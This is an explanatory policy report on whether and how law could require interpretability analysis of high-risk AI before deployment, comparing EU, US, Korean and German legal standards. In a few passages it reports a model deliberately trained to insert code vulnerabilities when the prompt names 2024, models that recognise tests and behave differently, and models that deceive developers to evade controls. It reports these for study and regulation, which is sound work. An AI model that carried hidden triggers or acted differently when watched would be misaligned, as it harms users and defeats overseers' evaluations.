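# Mandatory interpretability analysis before deploying high-risk AI systems

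## What interpretability analysis is and what a legal mandate would have to specify

Interpretability analysis is the study of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces its outputs. An analyst can measure how the outputs depend on the inputs, or inspect what the system computes between the two. A legal mandate would bar companies from selling or using certain systems until somebody had done this analysis.

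The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, offers one way to identify the systems a mandate might cover. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment and regulated products such as medical devices, and puts the most capable general-purpose models in a different category with separate duties. Two examples, one from each category, illustrate most of the difficulties. The first is a credit-scoring model that a software firm (the "provider") develops and a bank (the "deployer") uses to accept or refuse loan applications. The second is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learns from vast amounts of text and which people use for tasks ranging from drafting letters to writing software.

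### Why nobody can read a trained network like a program

An older lending program might contain the line "refuse if monthly debts exceed 40 per cent of income". A programmer wrote that line for a reason, and an auditor who wants to know why the program refused someone can find it. A neural network, the type of system behind most recent AI, uses a long sequence of arithmetic instead of such lines. It takes the applicant's details as numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. It repeats this in each following layer with another set of weights, and the last layer produces a score.

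Those weights start out random, and an algorithm adjusts them during training. The developer runs the network on past loans and compares its scores with how those loans turned out. The algorithm then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the process repeats many thousands of times. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". If the finished model marks applicants down for debt, it does so because of a pattern in the past loans, and it may also mark them down for something the developer never thought of.

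While the network processes an applicant, it also produces a mass of intermediate numbers, called activations, which change from one applicant to the next while the weights stay the same. The developer can print out both the weights and the activations, but nothing labels what the numbers represent. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes ordinary networks as tangles in which each unit, or neuron, connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform several unrelated functions rather than stand for one recognisable thing. Larger networks are even harder to interpret. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the company's researchers identified more than 30 million concepts in the activations of one medium-sized commercial language model, and that they suspect even a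 small model holds a billion or more.

Not every system in a high-risk use is like this. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Get Your Act Together*, give the example of linear regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs. A reasonably skilled person can see how such a model gets from input to output without further analysis, but the weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson, who needs somebody, or some tool, to turn them into reasons. Whether a bank that scores its customers with a short weighted sum already satisfies a duty of "interpretability" therefore depends on whether the legislator meant interpretable to experts or to applicants.

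### Three activities that go under one name

If a bank refuses a woman's loan application and she asks why, a useful answer explains her case alone, by naming the details that counted most against her or the change that would have got her the loan. She needs this to correct a mistake or contest the refusal. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments as a field where the law already requires explainable decisions, which prevents lenders from using opaque models.

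The bank's regulator instead wants to know how the model treats applicants generally, such as whether the score falls steadily as debt rises or drops sharply at some point, and whether postcode stands in for ethnicity, which the bank may not use. Collecting explanations of individual decisions does not establish this general logic, because each covers one applicant and the next may fall under another pattern. A good general description is also not enough to explain a particular refusal, because the model may combine two harmless details in a way that the description leaves out.

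Searching for hidden faults is a different task, because the searcher has no particular output to explain and often does not know what the fault would look like. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. An explanation of any one answer to a 2023 prompt would have been accurate and reassuring, and so would a general account of how the model writes code, unless its author happened to know that the date mattered.

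Developers now do some of this searching before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into readable text. The researchers used it in the audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the activations indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test, although its written output did not mention one.

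The activities overlap across the two kinds of system. A credit model can also have a hidden fault, such as reliance on a quirk of old loan records that will disappear next year, and a firm that ranks job applicants with a language model may have to give them reasons for its decisions. But most of the pressure to analyze the credit model comes from people who want a decision explained, while for the language model it comes from people worried about harms that have not yet happened.

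Writers often do not distinguish between these things. *Transparent AI* (2025) counts transparency duties, human oversight and the individual's right to an explanation all as "comprehensive AI interpretability requirements". In their Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that AI's creators admit "they can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it", as if understanding were a single thing that one has or lacks. The AI Act is more precise. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) quotes separate phrases from it for a system's general logic, the interpretation of its outputs and the explanation of a decision.

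Part of the confusion arises because computer scientists and lawyers mean different things by transparency. According to Gyevnar and colleagues, computer scientists treat it as a property of the algorithm alone, whereas lawyers treat it as a quality of the dealings between a system, its developers, its users and society, and value it mainly because it lets people assign responsibility when something goes wrong. An engineer can therefore meet the technical standard in full without helping the refused applicant contest her refusal.

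### Methods, and how they differ from testing behaviour

The default way to assess a model is behavioural evaluation, which means giving it chosen inputs and looking only at what it does. For the credit model, this means scoring past applicants and checking who repaid. For the language model, it means exams, simulated tasks and attempts to provoke misconduct. Such tests are fast and cheap, and Barez and colleagues regard them as indispensable. But they cannot distinguish between two models that give identical answers for different reasons, even if one relies on a shortcut that fails when conditions change. Tests can also confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. For example, a tester who did not try the year 2024 would have passed the sabotaging model.

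The most capable models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Reading a model's written reasoning used to offer some protection against this. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so an inspector who reads only the text may see less of the reasoning that matters.

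Interpretability methods try to get at the reasons. Four families matter most for a mandate.

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to one output. For example, it might show how many points an applicant lost for debt and gained for years in the same job. It identifies which inputs mattered but does not show how the model used them.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. An analyst could use one to test whether the credit model's activations reveal an applicant's sex, even though the bank never entered it. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

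A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to represent the model's activations using only a few components from a very large set. They then try to label the components, with labels such as Amodei's example "genres of music that express discontent".

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. OpenAI's researchers isolated one in a small model they had trained to have few connections. The circuit closes quoted text in Python code with the correct quotation mark, single or double, by detecting which mark opened the text and copying it to the end. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

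That explanation is about as complete as any in this field, and it concerns only a quotation mark. Barez and colleagues say that verifying the absence of a capability is one of the tasks that most need analysis of a model's internals. They also warn that such analyses are often incomplete, since finding one pathway to a behaviour does not rule out others. The analysis is needed, but that does not show that the methods can provide it.

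### One sentence of law, and what it leaves out

A statute might contain the clause "the provider shall conduct an interpretability analysis". In response, one firm that sells a credit-scoring model to banks might run an attribution tool on 500 old applications, find that income and existing debt influence the scores most, and file a dozen pages of bar charts. A rival firm might train probes on its own model's activations, find that they reveal an applicant's ethnicity with fair accuracy, write this up, and start selling the model the following week.

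Both firms have complied with the clause, but no regulator could compare their filings. The first firm can tell a refused applicant something about her case but doesn't know whether its model has picked up ethnicity. The second firm does know this, but it can't explain any individual refusal, and the clause didn't oblige it to act on what it found. Because the clause doesn't specify which behaviors to analyze, a language-model company could comply by carefully explaining how its model closes quotation marks.

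Amodei raised this sort of problem in 2025 when he argued against compulsory analysis, at least for the time being. He wrote that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do", and he preferred a duty to disclose whatever testing they did. This is a fair objection to the one-sentence clause. Whether it also applies to a better clause depends on whether a drafter can specify seven things, which the table lists for both examples. The entries, including the numbers, are only illustrations.

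| What the rule must settle | Credit-scoring model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Every model whose score decides a consumer loan | Every model trained with more than a set amount of computing |
| Question | Which details led to this refusal? | Does some trigger switch on harmful behaviour? |
| Method | One named attribution method with fixed settings | Probes, plus a method of a different family |
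| Reliability | A second analyst finds the same main reasons in 95 cases out of 100 | Analysts find nine in ten of the faults that another team planted |
| Checker | The financial regulator, on a sample of files | An outside laboratory with access to the weights |
| Bad result | A bank employee decides the application afresh | No release until the provider repairs the model and repeats the analysis |
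| Revision | Review every three years | Review every six months |

Models change after release, which makes it harder to specify which systems a mandate covers. If the bank retrains its model each quarter on new loans, an analysis from January no longer describes the model in use by summer. The drafter therefore has to decide how much a model can change before it counts as a new system.

A legal mandate would have to specify what question the analysis must answer, and for whom, before it specifies a method. If it doesn't name an audience, the provider is left to choose one. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that interpretability work becomes more useful when it is explicit about its audience and the decisions it is meant to support. In their example, a clinician needs to know which features support a diagnosis, while a policymaker relies on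 a summary of the whole system.

Leaving the method open also has a drawback, because a provider can try several methods and file the most flattering explanation. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that different methods can explain the same data very differently.

Reliability is probably the hardest requirement to specify. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing to explain. A rule could at least require analysts to run their method on such a network and show that it finds nothing. Analysts also need to agree with each other. *Explanation Multiplicity* treats two auditors reaching the same conclusion as the whole point of an audit, but peer review does not ensure this. Lan, Oozeer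 and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, cite two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about one mechanism until a third found both partly right. Even agreement is not enough, since two analysts using the same faulty tool will reach the same wrong conclusion.

Who can check an analysis depends on the method. An outsider can repeat many attribution analyses by feeding inputs to the credit model and recording the scores. Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits require white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and activations, which the companies with the most powerful models often do not share.

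The law would also have to specify what happens when an analysis finds no problems but explains little about the model. If that counts as a pass, the safest choice for a developer is to commission the least thorough analysis. If it counts as a failure, the mandate may effectively ban any model too large for current methods.

Revision matters because the field changes quickly. In 2025 Amodei hoped that work on features and circuits would lead to a reliable "MRI for AI". Lindsey writes that in the year to December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted substantially away from the long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms and towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A statute that had required the earlier approach would already need amending.

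Drafters can fill in most of these entries for other kinds of duty. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) drops his earlier preference for disclosure alone and proposes compulsory testing of models above a threshold of computing power. A qualified third party would assess four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block a release if the risks proved unacceptable. The proposal specifies the coverage, question, checker and consequence, and leaves the methods to standards that the evaluators would follow. None of the elements it lists requires anyone to examine the model's internals.

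## What current law asks providers to explain

Lawmakers have so far mostly specified what an explanation must achieve and left the method to the company. They require information that a bank employee can use, for example, or reasons that a refused applicant can contest. Sometimes a company can comply using its own design notes. In other cases it cannot comply honestly without studying the trained model, so even though the law does not mention interpretability analysis, it requires one in practice.

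The EU AI Act contains the fullest set of such duties, but most of them do not apply yet. Those for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, attributes the delay to late European standards and missing guidance in its overview, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

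The amendment did not change the wording of the explanation duties, but many systems may never fall under them. The rules will cover systems already on the market when they start only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that buys its credit model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years outside these rules. It is debatable whether retraining the model each quarter on new loans counts as a significant change in design. For regulated products, the European Commission can also limit particular duties, including those on transparency and human oversight, where the law for that sector already protects people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify where these limits apply.

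### Before a high-risk system goes on sale

Article 13's basic standard is that the provider, here the firm that sells the credit model, must design the system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" (European Commission, *Article 13*). The provider must meet this standard before the sale, and owes it to the bank rather than the applicant.

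"Interpret" could mean understanding what an output means or understanding why the system produced it. Suppose the model gives an applicant 540 points, and the provider's instructions state that one in five past applicants with that score failed to repay. The bank's employee now knows what the score means but not why this applicant got it, and that may be enough for Article 13. Its list of what the instructions must contain has one item for information that helps deployers interpret the output and a separate item for the system's technical ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output". Both items apply only "where applicable", so a provider whose product has no explanation feature could argue that it has nothing to describe. *Recital 72*, in the EU AI Act's preamble, supports a wider reading because it refers to deployers being able to "understand how the AI system works",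 but recitals only help courts interpret a law and create no duties of their own.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people who supervise a system while it runs to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This is the closest the provisions on high-risk systems come to naming interpretability methods. But the phrase does not specify any method, and it mentions the tools only as an example of what to take into account. The word "available" also suggests that providers may use existing tools and methods and need not invent new ones.

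The neighbouring items in Article 14 support a strict reading of this one. They require that supervisors stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, and be able to disregard or reverse that output. A bank employee can hardly know when to overrule a score of 540 without some idea of what produced it. On this argument, human oversight requires reasons for individual scores even if Article 13 does not. A provider could reply that the loan application and the model's error rates already give the employee enough to judge by, and neither article settles whether they do.

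Before the sale, the provider must also prepare a technical file for the authorities and for notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify some products. However, the provider of a credit-scoring model normally assesses its own compliance, so an authority may see the file only if it asks for it.

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. Point 2(b) on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page covers the system's "general logic", what the provider designed it to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". Engineers use "parameters" for a network's weights, and nobody can state the relevance of each of thousands or billions of weights. If the drafters meant inputs such as income and debt, a feature attribution study would be the natural evidence.

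But all of this comes under the heading of "design specifications", and a trained network does things that nobody designed. The provider can truthfully write that its model predicts default from 40 inputs and minimises prediction error, and that its developers chose a network of a certain size. It can leave out that the model infers ethnicity from postcode, because that was never a design choice and the provider may not know about it. Other parts of the annex partly close this gap by requiring test reports to cover potentially discriminatory impacts and the provider to describe foreseeable unintended outcomes. But the provider can meet both requirements with behavioural evaluation alone, for instance by comparing refusal rates between groups.

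Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret the outputs. The provider therefore has to supply explanation tools and also consider whether they are adequate. The annex does not require evidence of faithfulness, meaning evidence that an explanation matches what the model computed, although this assessment would be an obvious place for it. A provider could assess its tools by asking bank employees whether they find the charts helpful.

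Smaller firms will file less under the 2026 amendment. Small and medium-sized companies and the next size up (firms with fewer than 750 employees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum) may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. Many firms that sell credit or recruitment software are probably small enough to qualify, so the form's treatment of "general logic" may matter more in practice than the wording of Annex IV.

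### What a refused applicant can demand

Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out the conditions. The deployer must have based the decision on a high-risk system's output. The system must fall under Annex III, which leaves out medical devices and other regulated products, and must not be for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If these conditions are met, the person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't set a deadline for the answer or specify a method.

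It is also unclear how detailed the explanation must be. A bank might write to the applicant that its system gave her 540 points and that the bank refuses everyone below 600. This describes the system's role, and arguably the main elements of the bank's decision, but it does not help her find out whether the score is based on a mistake. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for Article 86. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the information must let consumers challenge AI decisions effectively, a standard the bank's letter would not meet.

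A bank that wants to give a better answer depends on what the provider built. Article 13 ties the required degree of transparency to the obligations in the Act's section on providers and deployers, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. The Act therefore does not expressly require the provider to help the bank answer the question an applicant is most likely to ask. A careful bank would have to require that help in its purchase contract.

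Another problem is that the right to an explanation in Article 86 has begun to apply, but the rules that determine which systems it covers have not. The July 2026 amendment postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III. One of those sections contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the amended EU AI Act's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows. The amendment did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so an annotated copy of the EU AI Act's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. The amendment does not reconcile the two, and a bank that received a request for an explanation today could plausibly refuse it.

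Data protection law makes it harder to refuse an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, normally within a month of asking. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what that phrase requires in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (case C-203/22).

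The dispute began when an Austrian phone operator refused a contract to a customer, known as CK, because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the contract would have cost EUR 10 a month, and her credit score was in fact good. The case went through the Austrian authorities for years before a Vienna court referred it to the CJEU in February 2022. The CJEU took another three years to answer.

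The Court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). CK must be able to learn which of her data the agency used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, as the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch notes. By the same reasoning, a company could not comply by publishing its model's weights, even though that would disclose everything the model computes. The Court suggested that a company could instead tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. For example, CK might have learned that she would have passed with two more years at the same address.

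The ruling also requires the company to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, which comes close to a legal demand for faithfulness. If a bank takes its reasons from an attribution tool whose scores do not reflect how the model used the applicant's details, the bank's explanation is inaccurate, even if it is clear and concise. The Court did not discuss how to check whether an explanation of a neural network's decision meets this requirement.

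Companies cannot avoid the duty simply by invoking trade secrets. A company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in that case. A national rule that always excludes such information from disclosure is unlawful.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those taken without meaningful human involvement, while Article 86 also covers decisions that a bank employee makes on the basis of a score. The Court narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, treating the score itself as the automated decision where the lender draws strongly on it. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, also entitles borrowers to a comprehensible explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment, including its logic. Since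 Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, it may matter less for loans than for jobs.

All of these rights take effect after a decision. They have some influence before deployment, because a bank that expects requests for explanations has reason to buy a model whose decisions it can explain, but no authority checks in advance that the bank can explain them.

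### The largest general-purpose models

None of these rights helps anyone find a hidden fault in a large language model. The AI Act instead requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce the risks. These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its drafters assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

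Companies that sign the Code must evaluate each model with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", a term whose legal meaning is a separate question. The chapter gives examples: sets of questions and answers, benchmarks, assigned tasks, simulations, attempts to provoke misconduct, studies of how much the model helps people to do something dangerous, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it. All but the last are plainly forms of behavioural evaluation, and researchers can study a model organism from its behaviour alone. Interpretability analysis is not on the list, so a company can leave it out without skipping anything the Code mentions. The list is open, however, so a company may use it, and the open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour that the Code also requires could include looking inside the model.

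Elsewhere in the chapter, an appendix lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a source of systemic risk, along with others such as weak security and access to tools. A signatory must consider these sources when it identifies its model's risks, but the Code does not require it to make the model more explainable. It could record that nobody understands the model's internals well and address the resulting risk by other means, such as output filters.

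The glossary contains another reference, under internal validity, which means that an evaluation's results are accurate for the setting where evaluators ran it. A company may show this by, among other things, "using transparency-increasing techniques". The example in brackets is the model's written reasoning, provided that evaluators can read it and that it is representative of the model's "inner workings". Reading this text is not an analysis of the model's internals. Evaluators cannot tell from the text alone whether it represents what the model computed, so they would have to compare it with other evidence, such as the model's activations. The requirement that the reasoning be representative has become more pressing since the drafters wrote it, because Anthropic reports that its newest model solves more problems without writing out its reasoning.

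The most concrete provision is that teams evaluating a model must get adequate access to it, "including, as appropriate", its activations, its gradients (which measure how sensitive an output is to each internal number), its raw scores before it picks a word, its reasoning text, and a version with the fewest safety measures. Outside evaluators are entitled to the same access, subject to security checks. With this access, an evaluator could train probes or trace a circuit. The minimum period suggested in the chapter for most risks and methods is twenty working days, with no claim that this is enough for any particular kind of internal analysis.

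Whether an evaluator gets access to activations depends on the phrase "as appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. An evaluator who plans only benchmarks does not need activations, but one who wants to know whether the model behaves well merely because it recognises the test has a strong case for them, since signatories must also minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. The company first decides what access is appropriate, and it may weigh the danger that wider access makes the model easier to steal. After release, the Code provides for outside researchers to have access to the model, its reasoning text and its least restricted version, but does not list activations or gradients.

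The company reports the results to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, and completes the report before placing the model on the market. It may deliver the report up to 15 working days late if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe how the company ran its evaluations and what access each team had. It must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but it does not have to include an equivalent sample of evidence from the model's internals.

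The Code requires a company to revise its report when a material improvement in evaluation methods undermines its earlier assessment. If a new interpretability tool began to find faults that behavioural tests miss, a company could have to reconsider a model it had already released. The Code's open wording has the advantage of covering such a tool without naming it, but it also lets the company decide, at least at first, whether the tool is good enough to count as a material improvement.

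The July 2026 amendment goes further for some products by letting the AI Office order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explanations of them. This power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the firm that trained the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It does not cover banks' AI systems in their regulated business. The power might one day lead to compulsory analysis of a model's internals, but only when the AI Office requests it, and companies cannot provide explanations that no method can produce.

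### Credit notices in the United States and the Korean AI law

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score does not satisfy the rule, so the European bank's letter about 540 points would be unlawful in the United States. The rule's official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

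Unlike the European rules, the commentary also describes ways to select the reasons. The methods it describes apply to a traditional scorecard, which assigns points for each factor. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the factors where she fell furthest short. Another uses the average for all applicants. Any other method that produces substantially similar results is acceptable.

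Even these simple methods can disagree. In an invented example, an applicant earns 15 points for her level of debt and 12 for her time in her job. People who only just passed average 30 and 22, so she falls short of them by 15 and 10, and debt is the main reason. Applicants as a whole average 32 and 35, so she falls short of them by 17 and 23, and time in her job is the main reason. The regulator has in effect accepted either explanation of the same refusal. With two factors, only the order changes, but with 40 factors and room for four reasons, an applicant could receive different reasons depending on the method. A neural network has no points per factor to compare, so the lender first needs a method that assigns them.

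In a 2022 circular on such models, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the rule, said that a lender cannot excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. A lender who cannot identify the specific reasons, it said, should not use the model. It also warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation. The circular is guidance, which the agency can withdraw without changing the regulation, but the duty to give specific reasons does not depend on it. Amodei's remark that the law keeps opaque models out of mortgage lending is therefore roughly right, but the law does so indirectly, since a lender may use a neural network if it can support the reasons it gives.

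South Korea took nearly the opposite approach to models that are hard to explain. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan screening and hiring. A company that offers such a system must draw up and carry out a plan to explain the final result and the main criteria behind it, and to provide an overview of the training data, but only as far as is technically feasible. The law also states as a general principle that people affected by AI should be able to obtain a clear and meaningful explanation, within similar limits. It does not specify a method of explanation. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so there is little enforcement to show how strictly it will interpret the feasibility limit.

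The American and Korean rules differ in what they require when nobody can explain a model. The American rule requires the lender to find a method or use a simpler model. Under the Korean rule, the lender's duty shrinks as the model becomes harder to explain, so a lender with a more opaque model might lawfully tell applicants less. That gives companies an incentive to use opaque models. A feasibility limit still has some merit, because demanding explanations that no method can supply may lead companies to give confident but invented ones, and an applicant who acts on a false reason could be worse off than one who knows that the reason is unknown. The EU has not fully adopted either rule. Article 13 has no exception for technical difficulty, but its requirement of an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency leaves room to argue for one.

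### State laws on frontier models

California and New York have enacted the main American laws on the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework that explains to the public how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises those assessments and outside evaluators' role in them.

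SB 53 requires developers to report certain safety incidents. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer might detect such deception by reading the model's activations, but the statute neither mentions interpretability analysis nor requires it. Developers decide how to assess their models and must disclose what they decide.

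New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, relies on published safety frameworks and on incident reports, which developers must file within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill did not require developers to analyze a model's internals, and the changes the governor announced did not add that requirement. The evidence is slightly weaker than for California, because the final wording is newer and much of the commentary describes the earlier bill.

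None of the laws in the table below requires a provider to carry out interpretability analysis before deployment. Laws outside the table may mention such analysis, since regulators of medicine, finance and public services issue many technical rules of their own. The table also includes the Code of Practice, although it is voluntary.

| Duty | Owed to | Question to answer | When due | Method named |
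|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer | What does the output mean, and how should I use it? | Before sale, from December 2027 (products: August 2028) | None |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(c) | People who supervise the system | Am I reading this output correctly? | Built in before sale, same dates | "Interpretation tools and methods available", none specified |
| AI Act, Annex IV, points 2(b) and 2(e) | Authorities and notified bodies | What is the general logic, and what helps deployers interpret outputs? | In the file before sale, same dates | None |
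| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person, from the deployer | What part did the system play, and what were the main elements of the decision? | On request after a decision; start date August 2026, but classification rules follow in December 2027 | None |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), as read in C-203/22 | Affected person | How did you use my data to reach this result? | Normally within a month of a request | None required; the Court suggested showing how different data would change the result |
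| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | AI Office | Why are the model's systemic risks acceptable? | By release, with a short extension possible, then updates | Mostly behavioural examples; access to activations and gradients "as appropriate" |
| US Regulation B | Credit applicant | What were the principal reasons for refusal? | Notice within 30 days of a complete application | Two examples for scorecards; similar methods allowed |
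| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Affected person, in principle | What were the result and its main criteria, as far as technically feasible? | Under a plan the company must carry out, since January 2026 | None |
| California, SB 53 | Mainly the public | How did you assess catastrophic risks? | By release, since January 2026 | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | The public and the state | How do you manage severe risks? | From January 2027 | None in the bill or the announced changes |

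## Legal tests for when a technical method is mature enough

Since these laws name hardly any methods, somebody else has to decide whether a method is good enough to rely on. Legislators faced this problem long before AI, with steam boilers, buildings and nuclear reactors. They mostly wrote statutes that refer to current technical knowledge instead of spelling it out. The phrases they used sound alike but differ in how many experts must agree on a method before it meets the legal standard.

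### The three levels in the Kalkar decision

The best-known ranking of these phrases comes from the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In December 1972 the German authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a nearby farm sued. German law allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of "existing scientific knowledge and technology". An appeal court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous machine. The Constitutional Court disagreed. It held that rigid rules would hold back both technology and safety, and that a legislature may choose an open phrase and leave authorities and courts to work out what it requires. The court compared three such phrases.

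"Generally accepted rules of technology" demands the most agreement. An authority or court only has to find out what most practising technicians think. According to Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*, the method must have stood the test of practice but need not be the best one available. Courts presume that published technical standards qualify, unless somebody shows otherwise. The phrase is easy to apply, but the judges noted that it lags behind new technology. The standards can lag even further, as German courts have warned in rulings that KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art* collects. (KAN is a German body that represents workplace safety in standards work.)

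The "state of the art" standard drops the requirements of general recognition and long use. Instead, according to Marburger's *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* (1981), experiments must show that the solution is suitable for practical use, even if few people have adopted it. The decision is harder because the authority can no longer rely on majority opinion and has to take sides in technicians' disputes, with advice from experts.

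"State of science and technology", the level the reactor had to meet, requires the least agreement and changes fastest. The licensing authority must consider the newest research, including work from neighbouring sciences. Marburger writes that an outsider's finding counts in principle as much as the prevailing view. The finding must still have been tested. He points out that if every untested theory counted, the level meant to give the most safety would allow the most error. The licensing authority has the main say in this assessment. A court filing published by IPPNW, a physicians' organisation that opposes nuclear power, cites a 1985 ruling that judges may not replace the executive's assessment of a scientific dispute with their own.

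Writers disagree about whether this strictest level is limited to what is technically feasible. KAN describes it as what is feasible at present, whereas Schmitz includes the latest scientific knowledge even if nobody can yet apply it. The full German judgment supports Schmitz. It requires the authority to refuse a licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary but nobody can yet provide it. This would be a severe rule for AI. If scientists concluded that a language model is safe to release only once hidden triggers for harmful behaviour have been ruled out, nobody could release the model until a method existed for ruling them out.

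A method can move through all three levels. Schmitz quotes a life cycle from TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, in which a measure begins as scientific knowledge, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and joins the generally accepted rules as its use spreads. It may eventually lose recognition, and then nobody should use it. One law could therefore require a new tool for reading a model's activations years before another law does.

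Heselhaus (2024), in *Der Stand der Technik im Schweizer Umweltrecht*, finds the same three ranked types in EU, Austrian and Swiss law as in German law. He sees speed as their main advantage, since the meaning of an open phrase changes as technology does, while a statute stays fixed until the next amendment. But companies and officials are less certain what the law requires on a given day.

### "State of the art" in the AI Act and the Code of Practice

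The term "state of the art" has several definitions. German workplace safety rules favour processes that have already succeeded in the field, according to KAN. The Bayerische Architektenkammer, the Bavarian chamber of architects, says practical trials are not essential. It also quotes the standards bodies' definition, a developed stage of technical capability based on established findings of science, technology and experience. The official guide to the EU's Machinery Directive also takes cost into account. A manufacturer must use the most effective means generally available on the market at a reasonable price, given the seriousness of the harm, but need not use solutions still in development.

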